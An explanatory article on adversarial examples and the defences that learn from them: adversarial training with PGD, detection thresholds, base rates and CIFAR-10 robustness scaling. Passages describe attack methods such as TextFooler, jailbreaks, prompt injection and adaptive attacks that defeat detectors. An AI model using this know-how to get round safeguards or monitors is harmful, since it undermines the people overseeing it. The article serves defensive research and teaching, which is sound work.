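# Adversarial training and tuned detection thresholds, and the attack data they need

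## Fooling examples, retraining, detection thresholds and attack data

A neural network can perform very well on ordinary inputs and still fail on a fooling example, which is an input deliberately altered or written to make a model handle it wrongly. Most of the technical literature calls this an "adversarial example". According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers had demonstrated fooling examples against spam filters by 2004, and about a decade later they found that deep image classifiers were just as easy to manipulate.

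Two common defences, adversarial training and detection, learn from attacks. Adversarial training trains or retrains the model on fooling examples paired with the correct response. A detector leaves the model unchanged, gives each input a suspicion score, and flags inputs that score above a threshold. For both, the defender may need attack data, meaning fooling examples or a program that produces them. The amount and kind needed depend on how each defence works.

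### A panda and a film review

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They raised or lowered every pixel's value by a tiny step, whichever increased the network's error. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The step was the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, so a person sees the same panda.

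They explain this mostly with arithmetic. A unit in a network multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are n pixels, the weights have average size m, and the attacker moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The sum then shifts by ε × m × n. A large picture has so many pixels that changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the sum. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its positive and negative changes mostly cancel.

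*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that fools text classifiers by replacing words. It deletes each word of a sentence in turn to find which ones most affect the classification, then swaps those words for near-synonyms until the classification changes. One film review in the test read, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which reversed the classifier's positive or negative label. With about one word in six changed, the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language network, fell from 86.0% to 11.5% on such reviews.

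The altered reviews mostly kept their meaning. Human judges gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time, so in a small share of cases the swap may have changed the meaning as well as fooled the model. This is rarely a concern with tiny pixel changes to images.

### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

The panda and the review are examples of two attack types. An attack type is a family of changes that an attacker may make, such as small pixel changes, spatial warping or rephrasing. Within a type, the perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, state the attacker's task formally: given a model f and an input x, find an altered input x′ such that

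‖x′ − x‖ < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The double bars stand for a measure of distance, and the choice of measure matters. For the panda, it was the largest change to any single pixel. Whether a budget is large or small also depends on the data: Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 for the panda but ε = 0.25 for handwritten digits, which stay readable under much heavier changes. For text, Jin and colleagues did not limit distance but required a minimum similarity in meaning between the two sentences, as measured by a separate language model.

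Robust accuracy measures a defence by the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. For image classifiers, researchers often measure it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Union accuracy is stricter, since it counts an input only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in a stated set. If a model classifies 60 out of 100 images correctly under pixel changes and 60 under warping, its union accuracy could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how many images are in both sets.

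Real attackers may exceed the budget or even use a different type of attack. NIST describes a study in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 fooling examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimising anything. An unseen attack is one whose type is absent from the data used to train or tune a defence, so a crop is an unseen attack for a defence trained only on tiny pixel changes.

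Attacks on language models have even looser limits. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model give help it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a document or web page that redirects a model reading it. Neither has to resemble any particular harmless input, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that attacks on language models usually have no distance limit. The broad definition of a fooling example allows for this, since Goodfellow (2018), who says he coined the term "adversarial example", had by then dropped the requirement that the change be small or imperceptible. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) calls even robustness to small bounded changes largely unsolved, so the field moved on to these less clearly defined attacks before solving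 the simpler problem.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish attackers who know only the model, those who also know roughly what sort of detector guards it, and those who know the detector completely. They cite an earlier study in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues broke all ten published detectors they tested by including the detector in the attack's objective. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where defences that did well on fixed sets of prompts failed once attackers could adapt.

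Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, accept that an attacker may know the classifier but find it less plausible that the attacker also knows every detail of a detector deployed beside it. That seems fair for a detector that a company keeps private, but much less so for one that anybody can download. In either case, a defence's score against attacks that don't adapt to it is at best an upper bound on how well it would do against attacks that do.

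### Retraining and scoring

Adversarial training adds the altered panda to the training set with the label "panda". Goodfellow and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, generating new fooling examples throughout training so that the attack always targeted the current network. This reduced the network's error rate on fooling examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, so the benefit came from the attack and not from extra variety in the pictures.

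This result was encouraging but narrow, because the network was tested on the same attack it was trained on. Its average confidence was still high, at 81.4%, on the fooling examples it got wrong. Its accuracy on ordinary digits improved slightly, which has not been typical. NIST lists lower accuracy among the limitations of adversarial training and describes an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

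A detector's task is easier than a classifier's in one respect, because it only has to determine that something is wrong with a picture, not that the picture shows a panda. The score can be based on almost anything, such as how unusual the wording is or how the input affects the model's internal activity. Many detectors build the score from benign and malicious reference examples and compare the input with them. Others use only benign examples and flag anything unusual. Miller and colleagues mention a detector that was trained on examples of attacks and caught known attacks but did poorly on unknown ones. A detector built only from benign data avoids this dependence on attack examples, but it relies on attacks looking unusual, and an attacker can try to make them look ordinary.

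### Where to put the threshold

A score does nothing until somebody decides how high is too high. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The usual method is to fix a false-positive budget first, written α, and let the threshold follow from it. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule as

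τ = the (1 − α) quantile of { s(x) : x in C },

where s(x) is the detector's score for input x, and C is the calibration data, here a set of benign inputs. The detector flags an input if its score exceeds τ.

A detection threshold can be set by sorting the scores of benign prompts. With 1,000 benign prompts and an allowed false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th lowest score, which leaves ten prompts above it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) sets the threshold for each of three published prompt-injection detectors this way, at the 0.99 quantile of benign scores, and keeps it fixed as the attacks change.

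The rule uses no attack data, and it limits false alarms without guaranteeing how many attacks the detector will catch. The limit holds only if later benign traffic resembles the calibration data, and only roughly if those data are few. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% limit, Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that chance alone could raise the actual false alarm rate to about 9%.

If a system runs k detectors, each with a false-positive budget of α, and flags an input when any of them does, the combined false-positive rate can reach k × α. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses three signals with a budget of 5% each and gets a combined rate of about 14%. Giving each detector a third of the total budget keeps the combined rate within that total, but each detector then has a stricter threshold and catches fewer attacks.

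A defender who has labelled attacks can choose the threshold another way. Score the attacks and the benign inputs, and for each candidate threshold work out both rates. The defender can then take the highest threshold that still catches, say, 90% of the attacks. Or the defender can put a price on each kind of mistake and minimise the expected cost per input,

p × (1 − true-positive rate) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-positive rate × cost of a false alarm,

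where p is the share of attacks in real traffic. This makes better use of what the defender knows. It also ties the threshold to the attacks in the sample, and if the next attack scores lower than those did, the 90% is gone.

### Rare attacks and the trouble with AUROC

The share p is usually tiny, so most alarms can be false even when the false-positive rate is low. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 90 attacks but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign requests, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

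Catching the last ten attacks would hardly change that proportion. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the alarms to be real. Axelsson made this argument about break-ins to computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In his example, 20 of 1,000,000 daily records belong to intrusions. With a perfect true-positive rate and a false-positive rate of 0.001%, 66% of alarms are real. Cutting the true-positive rate to 70% lowers that share only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 0.1% instead lowers it to about 2%.

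Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more alarms than analysts can handle. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, applied a rate of 0.37% to the packets arriving at one large network and got about 442,700 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy almost 37,000 analysts at a time. This problem doesn't show up in test sets, because they contain far too many attacks. Erbacher cites one in which attacks made up 40% of the data. With that mix, over 98% of the alarms from the detector in the example above would be real.

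The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. If every alarm goes to an analyst, 9,999 false alarms are unmanageable. If an alarm blocks the request, 9,999 people are refused for no reason. If it only triggers a second, slower check, a 1% false alarm rate may be acceptable.

Research papers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a random attack above a random benign input, whatever the threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-positive rates, including those too high for any service to be usable. If every attack scores higher than 94% of benign requests and lower than the other 6%, the AUROC is 0.94, but the detector catches no attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. In the service with a million requests, it would raise 59,994 false alarms before flagging its first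 attack.

A real detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a low false-positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a detector that reads a language model's internal activity, on Llama-2. Against one family of jailbreaks that add a specially chosen string to the request, its AUROC was 0.942, but it caught only 11.4% of them at a 5% false-positive budget and none at 1%. The missed attacks scored just below the 5% threshold, so letting the actual false-positive rate rise from 5.4% to 7.6% would have caught all of them.

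### Three kinds of access

"Access to attack data" can mean quite different things, and the two defences use them at different steps.

| Step | What the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Retraining on fresh attacks | An attack generator, the model itself and computing power |
| Retraining on a fixed set | Samples of observed attacks, with correct responses |
| Building a detector's score | Observed attacks and benign inputs, or benign inputs alone |
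| Setting a threshold from a false-positive budget | Benign traffic |
| Setting a threshold from a detection target or costs | Labelled attacks and benign traffic |
| Testing against an adaptive attacker | An attack generator aimed at the defended model |

An attack generator is a program that takes a model and an input and searches for a fooling example. It is the richest kind of access to attack data because it can make as many attacks as the defender has the computing power to run, and it can target the current model. It is also the most demanding kind, since the panda attack needs the model's internal gradients, and TextFooler, which needs only the model's outputs, queried BERT an average of 166 times for each short film review and 1,134 times for each long one. A generator also produces only the attack types programmed into it.

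After an incident, or after downloading someone else's collection, a defender has a fixed set of observed attacks. Jin and colleagues gathered reviews that had fooled BERT, added them to the training set, retrained BERT from scratch, and then ran TextFooler against the new version. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, and TextFooler had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. This gain is modest compared with the one on handwritten digits. The tasks and attacks differ too much for the comparison to establish whether fresh attacks explain the gap, but it is plausible that they do, because the stored reviews exploited the old model's weaknesses, while TextFooler could search for the new model's.

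Benign traffic is the easiest of the three to collect, because any service in use produces it, but it may always contain unnoticed attacks. If 1,000,000 requests include 100 such attacks, a false-alarm budget of 1% puts 10,000 requests above the threshold, and the attacks barely affect where it is set. A budget of 0.01%, close to what was needed for half the alarms to be real, puts only 100 requests above it. If the detector ranks attacks well, those 100 could be the attacks themselves. They would then use up the whole budget and make the threshold higher than it would be with clean data, so a later attack with a somewhat lower score could go undetected.

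## CIFAR-10 image classifiers trained on generated attacks

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. According to RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, a standard network gets about 95% of the test pictures right, but none once an attacker can change each pixel's colour values by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. All the CIFAR-10 results below use this limit, written as ε = 8/255.

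A defender in this setting can use the network's gradients to generate an unlimited supply of adversarial examples. Training is limited by the supply of ordinary images and computing power, and much of the progress since 2017 has come from using more of both.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem:

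min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its correct label and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. δ is the attacker's change to the picture, and S is the set of allowed changes, here those that move no pixel by more than ε. In the inner maximum, the attacker chooses δ to make the loss as large as possible, and in the outer minimum, the defender chooses θ to make that maximum loss as small as possible. If the result came close to zero, hardly any picture would have an allowed change that fooled the network. This would not cover attacks that use changes outside S.

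Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, which works like this:

1. Shift every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign shows, for each pixel, whether a higher or a lower value would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction.
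4. Pull back any pixel that has ended up more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Each round replaces δ with clip(δ + α × sign(gradient), −ε, ε). For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven rounds and α = 2/255. Goodfellow and colleagues' panda attack is the special case with one round, α = ε and no random shift. Several small steps usually work better than one big one because a deep network's gradient changes as the picture changes, so a big step along the first gradient can overshoot.

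After the attack, the defender updates the weights on the altered picture with its correct label. New weights also change what the best attack is, so it isn't obvious that this is a valid way to solve the outer problem. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case input is also a gradient of the worst-case loss, so following it downhill reduces that loss. The theorem's conditions don't hold for neural networks, because their functions have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues used the gradient anyway, and the loss on attacked training pictures fell steadily.

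### One update by hand

Suppose a classifier with two inputs has weights w = (2, −1) and outputs "positive" when the score w·x is above zero. The input x = (0.3, 0.4) belongs to the positive class and scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the classifier classifies it correctly.

The attacker may move each coordinate by ε = 0.1. Lowering the first coordinate and raising the second both reduce the score, so the worst case is x′ = (0.2, 0.5). Its score is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the classifier is now wrong.

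The defender trains on x′ with the label "positive". With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), and a learning rate of 1, the update adds x′ to the weights, multiplied by 1/(1 + e^(score)). At a score of −0.1 that factor is about 0.525, which gives

w = (2 + 0.525 × 0.2, −1 + 0.525 × 0.5) ≈ (2.105, −0.738).

The score of the original x rises to 0.336. The attacker can still lower it by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 0.1 × 2.843 ≈ 0.284, so the worst-case score is about +0.05. The classifier now classifies x correctly under any attack within the budget.

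An update on the unaltered x would also have made the worst case positive, but only by about 0.02. The attacked input produces a larger correction, and more of it goes to the second weight, which shrinks. That reduces the sum the attacker can exploit, which is the same sum that made the panda vulnerable.

The linear classifier in the example has the same gradient everywhere, so a single step finds the worst case. Deep networks are harder because the defender has to search for the worst case, and a poor search makes the training less effective.

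### How well it worked

Mądry and colleagues checked PGD's search by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients.

Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against the seven-round attack used in training, and 45.8% against a twenty-round version. When an attacker couldn't see the network and ran the seven-round attack on a separately trained copy instead, accuracy fell only to 64.2%. The method did much better on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where it kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from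 0 to 1.

The conjecture has held up fairly well. RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 method at 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the original 45.8%. Four other defences on the same list, all published in 2019 or 2020, score below 2%.

Network size mattered a great deal, because a robust classifier has to separate small boxes around the points instead of just the points themselves, which takes a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some of them gave every picture the same class. For their main CIFAR-10 result they made the layers ten times wider.

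Robustness also costs some ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary ones of the same design and found that the robust ones were 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. Many later defenders manage this trade-off with the TRADES loss, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019:

loss on the unaltered picture + β × (difference between the network's outputs for the unaltered and the attacked picture).

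The first term rewards correct answers and the second rewards answers that don't change under attack. A larger β puts more weight on stability. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, tried β values from 2 to 6 on one network. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. AutoAttack accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3 and was 70.69% with β = 6, so for that network, raising β past some point reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures without improving accuracy under attack.

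### The price of attacking every picture

Making attacks at will takes a lot of compute, because the defender has to run the network many times for each update. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the operations in a training iteration with a ten-round attack and the TRADES loss. Their unit is one forward pass, a single run of the network from picture to answer.

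| Part of the iteration | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack rounds, each with a forward pass and a gradient for the pixels | 20 |
| The network's output on the unaltered picture, for the attack | 1 |
| Outputs on both pictures, for the loss | 2 |
| Gradient for the weights, through both pictures | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

An ordinary training iteration takes about as much compute as three forward passes, one for the forward pass itself and two for the weight gradient. Adversarial training takes about nine times as much compute per iteration, and about three quarters of that goes into generating the attack.

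The obvious way to reduce computation is to use fewer rounds. One-step training was distrusted because Mądry and colleagues had found that it gave no protection against PGD at large budgets. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made it work by starting each attack from a random shift. Each of their iterations took about as much computation as two ordinary ones, and they trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes on a single graphics card. The original seven-round method took nearly 83 hours on their hardware.

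Most of that difference came from other shortcuts, such as a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. With the same shortcuts, seven-round training also reached 45% in about 17 minutes, so the one-step attack made training a bit less than three times as fast. Given more time, the seven-round version reached 50.69%, compared with 46.06% for the best one-step version.

One-step training can also fail suddenly, in the middle of a run that had been going well. With a random start and a step of 10/255, Wong and colleagues got that 46.06%. Raising the step to 16/255 gave 0.00%, as did starting from the unaltered picture with a step of 8/255. Both failed networks still classified 85% to 86% of unaltered pictures correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the failure. Wong and colleagues named this "catastrophic overfitting". The network becomes good at resisting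 the one-step attack used in training, but a PGD attack with the same budget fools it every time.

Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it adds variety, because without a random start the attack moves each pixel by exactly ε or not at all, and the network is never trained on anything in between. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this with a modified ten-round attack. Networks trained with it reached 50.64% accuracy, compared with 50.48% for the usual version, and the paper concluded that variety wasn't crucial. It proposed instead that a random start helps by making the total change smaller on average, because a one-step attack treats the network as linear, and that approximation is better over short distances.

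The second explanation also fits the failures better. It implies that the trick should stop working once the budget is large enough, and the same paper found that it did. Longer training also brings the problem back. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the training set to about the 70th.

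Wong and colleagues could detect a collapse by running PGD on a small batch of training pictures, and they stopped training when accuracy on that batch dropped. A defender who trains with a generator that takes little compute therefore still needs a stronger one to check for collapse. Stopping early only partly restored the two failed versions' accuracy against PGD, to about 39% and 40%.

### Why 50,000 pictures are too few

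In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network that lost much of its resistance to attack on new pictures. It withstood attacks on nearly all its training pictures but on only 47% of the test pictures. Its ordinary accuracy held up much better, at about 87% on the test set.

They proved that a gap like this can be unavoidable even for very simple data. Each example has d features, which have certain averages in the positive class and the opposite averages in the negative class, plus random noise. Working through this case with numbers shows why robustness needs more examples.

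Suppose there are 10,000 features, and each averages either +1 or −1 in the positive class. The noise in each has a standard deviation of 5, so any single feature is nearly useless, but all 10,000 together identify the class very reliably. A learner with just one positive example can use that example as the weights. For a new positive input, the weighted sum is then about 10,000, give or take 2,550, and almost never falls below zero, so one example is enough for ordinary accuracy.

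An attacker who can move each feature by 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' sizes. The weights come from a single noisy example, so they are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4.07. Their sizes add up to about 40,700, so the attacker can lower the score by about 10,200, which is more than the whole score. Under this attack, the classifier does slightly worse than a coin flip.

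Averaging 25 examples reduces the noise in the weights from 5 to 1. The average size of a weight drops to about 1.17, so the attacker can remove only about 2,900 from a score that is still about 10,000. The noisy weights did little harm on ordinary inputs because random errors mostly cancel. But an attacker can exploit every error at once, and averaging more examples makes those errors smaller.

Schmidt and colleagues proved a general rule for noise that grows in proportion to the fourth root of d. A single example still gives at most 1% ordinary error. For small fixed attack budgets ε above a certain size, averaging a constant times ε²√d examples is enough for 1% error under attack. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, no learning method can do much better than guessing under attack.

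The limit applies to every method because the attacker can exploit the learner's uncertainty about the class averages. After only a few examples, there is so little evidence that the best available estimate of these averages is close to zero in every feature. If each entry is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole estimate from a positive input, or add it to a negative one, without exceeding the budget. No learner that has seen only those few examples can then distinguish the two classes, whatever its algorithm or network size.

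Photographs aren't Gaussian noise, so the theorem doesn't predict how many pictures CIFAR-10 would need. Schmidt and colleagues also showed that the number depends on the kind of data, using a second model in which every feature is either −1 or +1. In that model, a classifier can first round each feature to the nearer value, which undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which probably explains much of the success on MNIST. Adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training examples a network needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

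Tests on SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, also covered a wide range of data sizes. As the amount of data grew, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

An unlimited supply of attacks doesn't fix this shortage, because a new attack on an old picture of a horse shows the network another way to disguise that horse, but not what other horses look like.

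The same shortage probably causes a second problem, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Adversarially trained networks get worse on new pictures if they train for too long, which ordinary networks usually don't. On CIFAR-10, the network's error rate on attacked test pictures fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, about halfway through training. It then rose to 51.4% by the end, although the loss on attacked training pictures kept falling. Unlike the collapse of one-step training, this decline is gradual and also affects networks trained with full PGD.

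With half the budget on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the error rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5%. The error of TRADES also rose, from 44.1% to 50.6% on CIFAR-10.

Rice and colleagues found that keeping the network from the best point in training worked as well as nearly all the improvements published since 2017. Plain PGD training with this early stopping had an error of 43.2%, compared with the published 43.4% for TRADES. They chose the best point using the test images, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but the TRADES figure had the same advantage. They also tried standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalizing large weights and randomly cutting out parts of the images. Of the remedies they tried, only adding more images did better than early stopping.

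### Manufacturing the ordinary images as well

A defender who is short of ordinary images can collect more. Two RobustBench entries from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) allow a fairly clean comparison because they share a network design. The model trained on CIFAR-10 alone reached 57.14% robust accuracy, and the model trained with extra images reached 65.87%.

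Since then the leading defenders have mostly generated their extra images. They use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. The defender trains the diffusion model on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, uses it to produce millions of new labeled ones, and attacks those during training like any other training images.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compiles results for different amounts of synthetic data. WideResNets are image networks whose names give their depth and width, and ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer, a newer design. An epoch is one pass through the training set, though researchers who train on synthetic images usually count every 50,000 images as one epoch.

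| Synthetic images | Networks | Epochs | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 200 | 55% with the plain method, up to 58% with additions |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 400–800 | 63–64% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10, ViT-B/2 | 500–2,400 | 67–68% for the WideResNet, 66–68% for ViT-B/2 |
| 50 million | Two versions of WideResNet-70-16, ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 71–72% |

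In the table, synthetic images appear to account for about 16 points, but the networks and the length of training also change from row to row. The 50-million row includes much larger WideResNets than the others. From 1 million to 20 million images, the WideResNet stays the same, but the number of epochs at least triples.

Wu and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They trained ViT-B/2 for 1,000 epochs each time and varied only the mix of real and generated images. Accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 56.85% with only real images to 73.77% with 90% generated images, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 77.16% to 94.40%. With no real images, accuracy under attack was still 73.56%. Transformers gain more from extra data than most networks, so the 17-point gain under attack may be near the high end, but the generated images clearly account for most of it.

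This result is strange because the diffusion model was trained only on those 50,000 pictures, so it can't have learned facts about horses that weren't in them. One plausible explanation is that the learner in Schmidt's theorem starts with no prior information about the data, while a diffusion model's design suits photographs and fills the gaps between real pictures sensibly. The choice of generator also matters, as well as the number of pictures. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 100 million images from an older generator at 63.38% robust accuracy, and the same network reached about that level with 1 million images from a newer generator.

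Huang and colleagues trained classifiers to match the diffusion model's internal activity as well as to resist attacks. That raised accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71% with no synthetic images, and from 71.31% to 72.03% with 50 million. So a classifier can learn something useful from the diffusion model without seeing any synthetic images, though the gain was smaller when it had them. They also suspect that the realism of synthetic images may matter less than most researchers assume, partly because earlier work found such images easier to classify than real ones.

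In practice, defenders can make up for much of the data shortage with generated images, but they need computing power both to generate the images and to attack each one.

### How far more computing can go

Bartoldson and colleagues set out to measure what that bill buys. In 238 training runs they varied the size of the network, the number of synthetic pictures and the quality of those pictures, and then fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic data the formula is

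loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E stays however large they get. Worse pictures increase both B and E, so past a certain point more of them can't make up for poor quality.

According to the formula, the network and the dataset should grow at roughly the same rate when the synthetic data is good. Earlier record holders used networks too large for the number of images. With the same computing budget as the previous WideResNet-70-16 record, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size. It scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network.

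Their largest network trained on 300 million different synthetic pictures, and on 500 million in total counting repeats. Training took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. The network classified 73.71% of test pictures correctly under AutoAttack and 93.68% of unaltered ones. The method of Mądry and colleagues gets 44.04% right on the same AutoAttack test, so seven years of work raised accuracy under attack by almost 30 points.

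That was still the top entry on RobustBench in April 2026. MeanSparse, a modification of the same network, scores higher on AutoAttack (75.28%), but an attack designed around the modification lowers that to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second. An older entry that combined a robust network with differential equations similarly dropped from 71.28% to 64.20%. A defence can score well on AutoAttack partly because it hinders the specific attacks AutoAttack uses.

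Wu and colleagues report 74.97% for ViT-L/2, a larger transformer that they trained for 10,000 epochs with 50 million synthetic images. RobustBench doesn't list the model, which would rank first there. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their formulas only to WideResNets, so the result suggests that a different architecture can still gain about a point.

The formulas predict that with more computing power alone, robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at roughly the same level. Getting close to it would take about 10^30 operations, which they estimate as 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. That is up to a billion times what their record network used, and the fitted curve may not hold that far out. The curve also assumes the same training method and type of network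 throughout, and researchers would have to measure language models separately. But even if the estimate is too high by a factor of a thousand, finding a better method would be much more practical than building a bigger computer.

### Attacked pictures that also fool people

A ceiling of 90% seems odd, because a small budget is supposed to keep an attack from changing what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore looked at the 2,629 test pictures that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, tried to classify them. The three people were on average 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the originals.

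An attacked picture counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave the correct label, or if one gave it with high confidence. Of the 2,629 pictures, 727 were invalid. In some of these, the original object was no longer recognizable. In 39% of them, the picture seemed to show a different class, and most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. It makes little sense to mark the network wrong on such a picture, because the original label no longer describes it.

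If people got all of the other 7,371 test pictures right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling from the formulas. The match is suggestive, but the human figure comes from three researchers who knew what the study was for and were looking at very small pictures. It also doesn't measure how robust people are, because the attack targeted the network.

A less robust network is usually easy to fool with changes that look like faint noise. To fool a highly robust one, the attack often has to change what the picture appears to show, and a budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough for that. Removing the 727 invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 96.46% on the remaining pictures, which still match their labels, so the network is about 17 points behind.

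## An image classifier that meets new attack types in sequence

The CIFAR-10 networks described so far were tested against the same attack type they were trained on. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied a defender who knows one attack type when the classifier goes into service and learns of three more afterwards. Each time, the defender gets a program that generates the new attack and must update the classifier without losing its resistance to the old ones.

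The classifier is judged by its loss when the attacker picks the worst known attack for each picture. A fairly high loss is acceptable for a short grace period after a new attack appears, but then it has to come down again. The defender therefore wants a classifier that already partly resists attacks it never trained on, and a quick way to update it.

This setting assumes that the defender finds out about each attack, which is realistic when researchers publish an attack with its code. If an attacker invents an attack and uses it without publishing it, the defender has to notice it and then write a program that reproduces it. Dai and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

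### Four ways to change a picture

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each of its 1,024 pixels, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The first attack type, ℓ2, limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to these numbers to 0.5.

The ℓ∞ attack moves no number in the picture by more than 8/255. The changes it allows overlap only partly with those ℓ2 allows. An ℓ2 attack that changes every number equally can move each by only about 2.3/255, well below the ℓ∞ limit, but one that changes a single number can move it by half the full range, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

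*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu et al., 2018) introduced spatial warping, or StAdv, which moves pixels instead of changing their values. For each pixel of the new image, the attacker chooses a small offset that gives the place in the original to copy the colour from. The attacker adjusts these offsets to fool the classifier while keeping the local distortion low.

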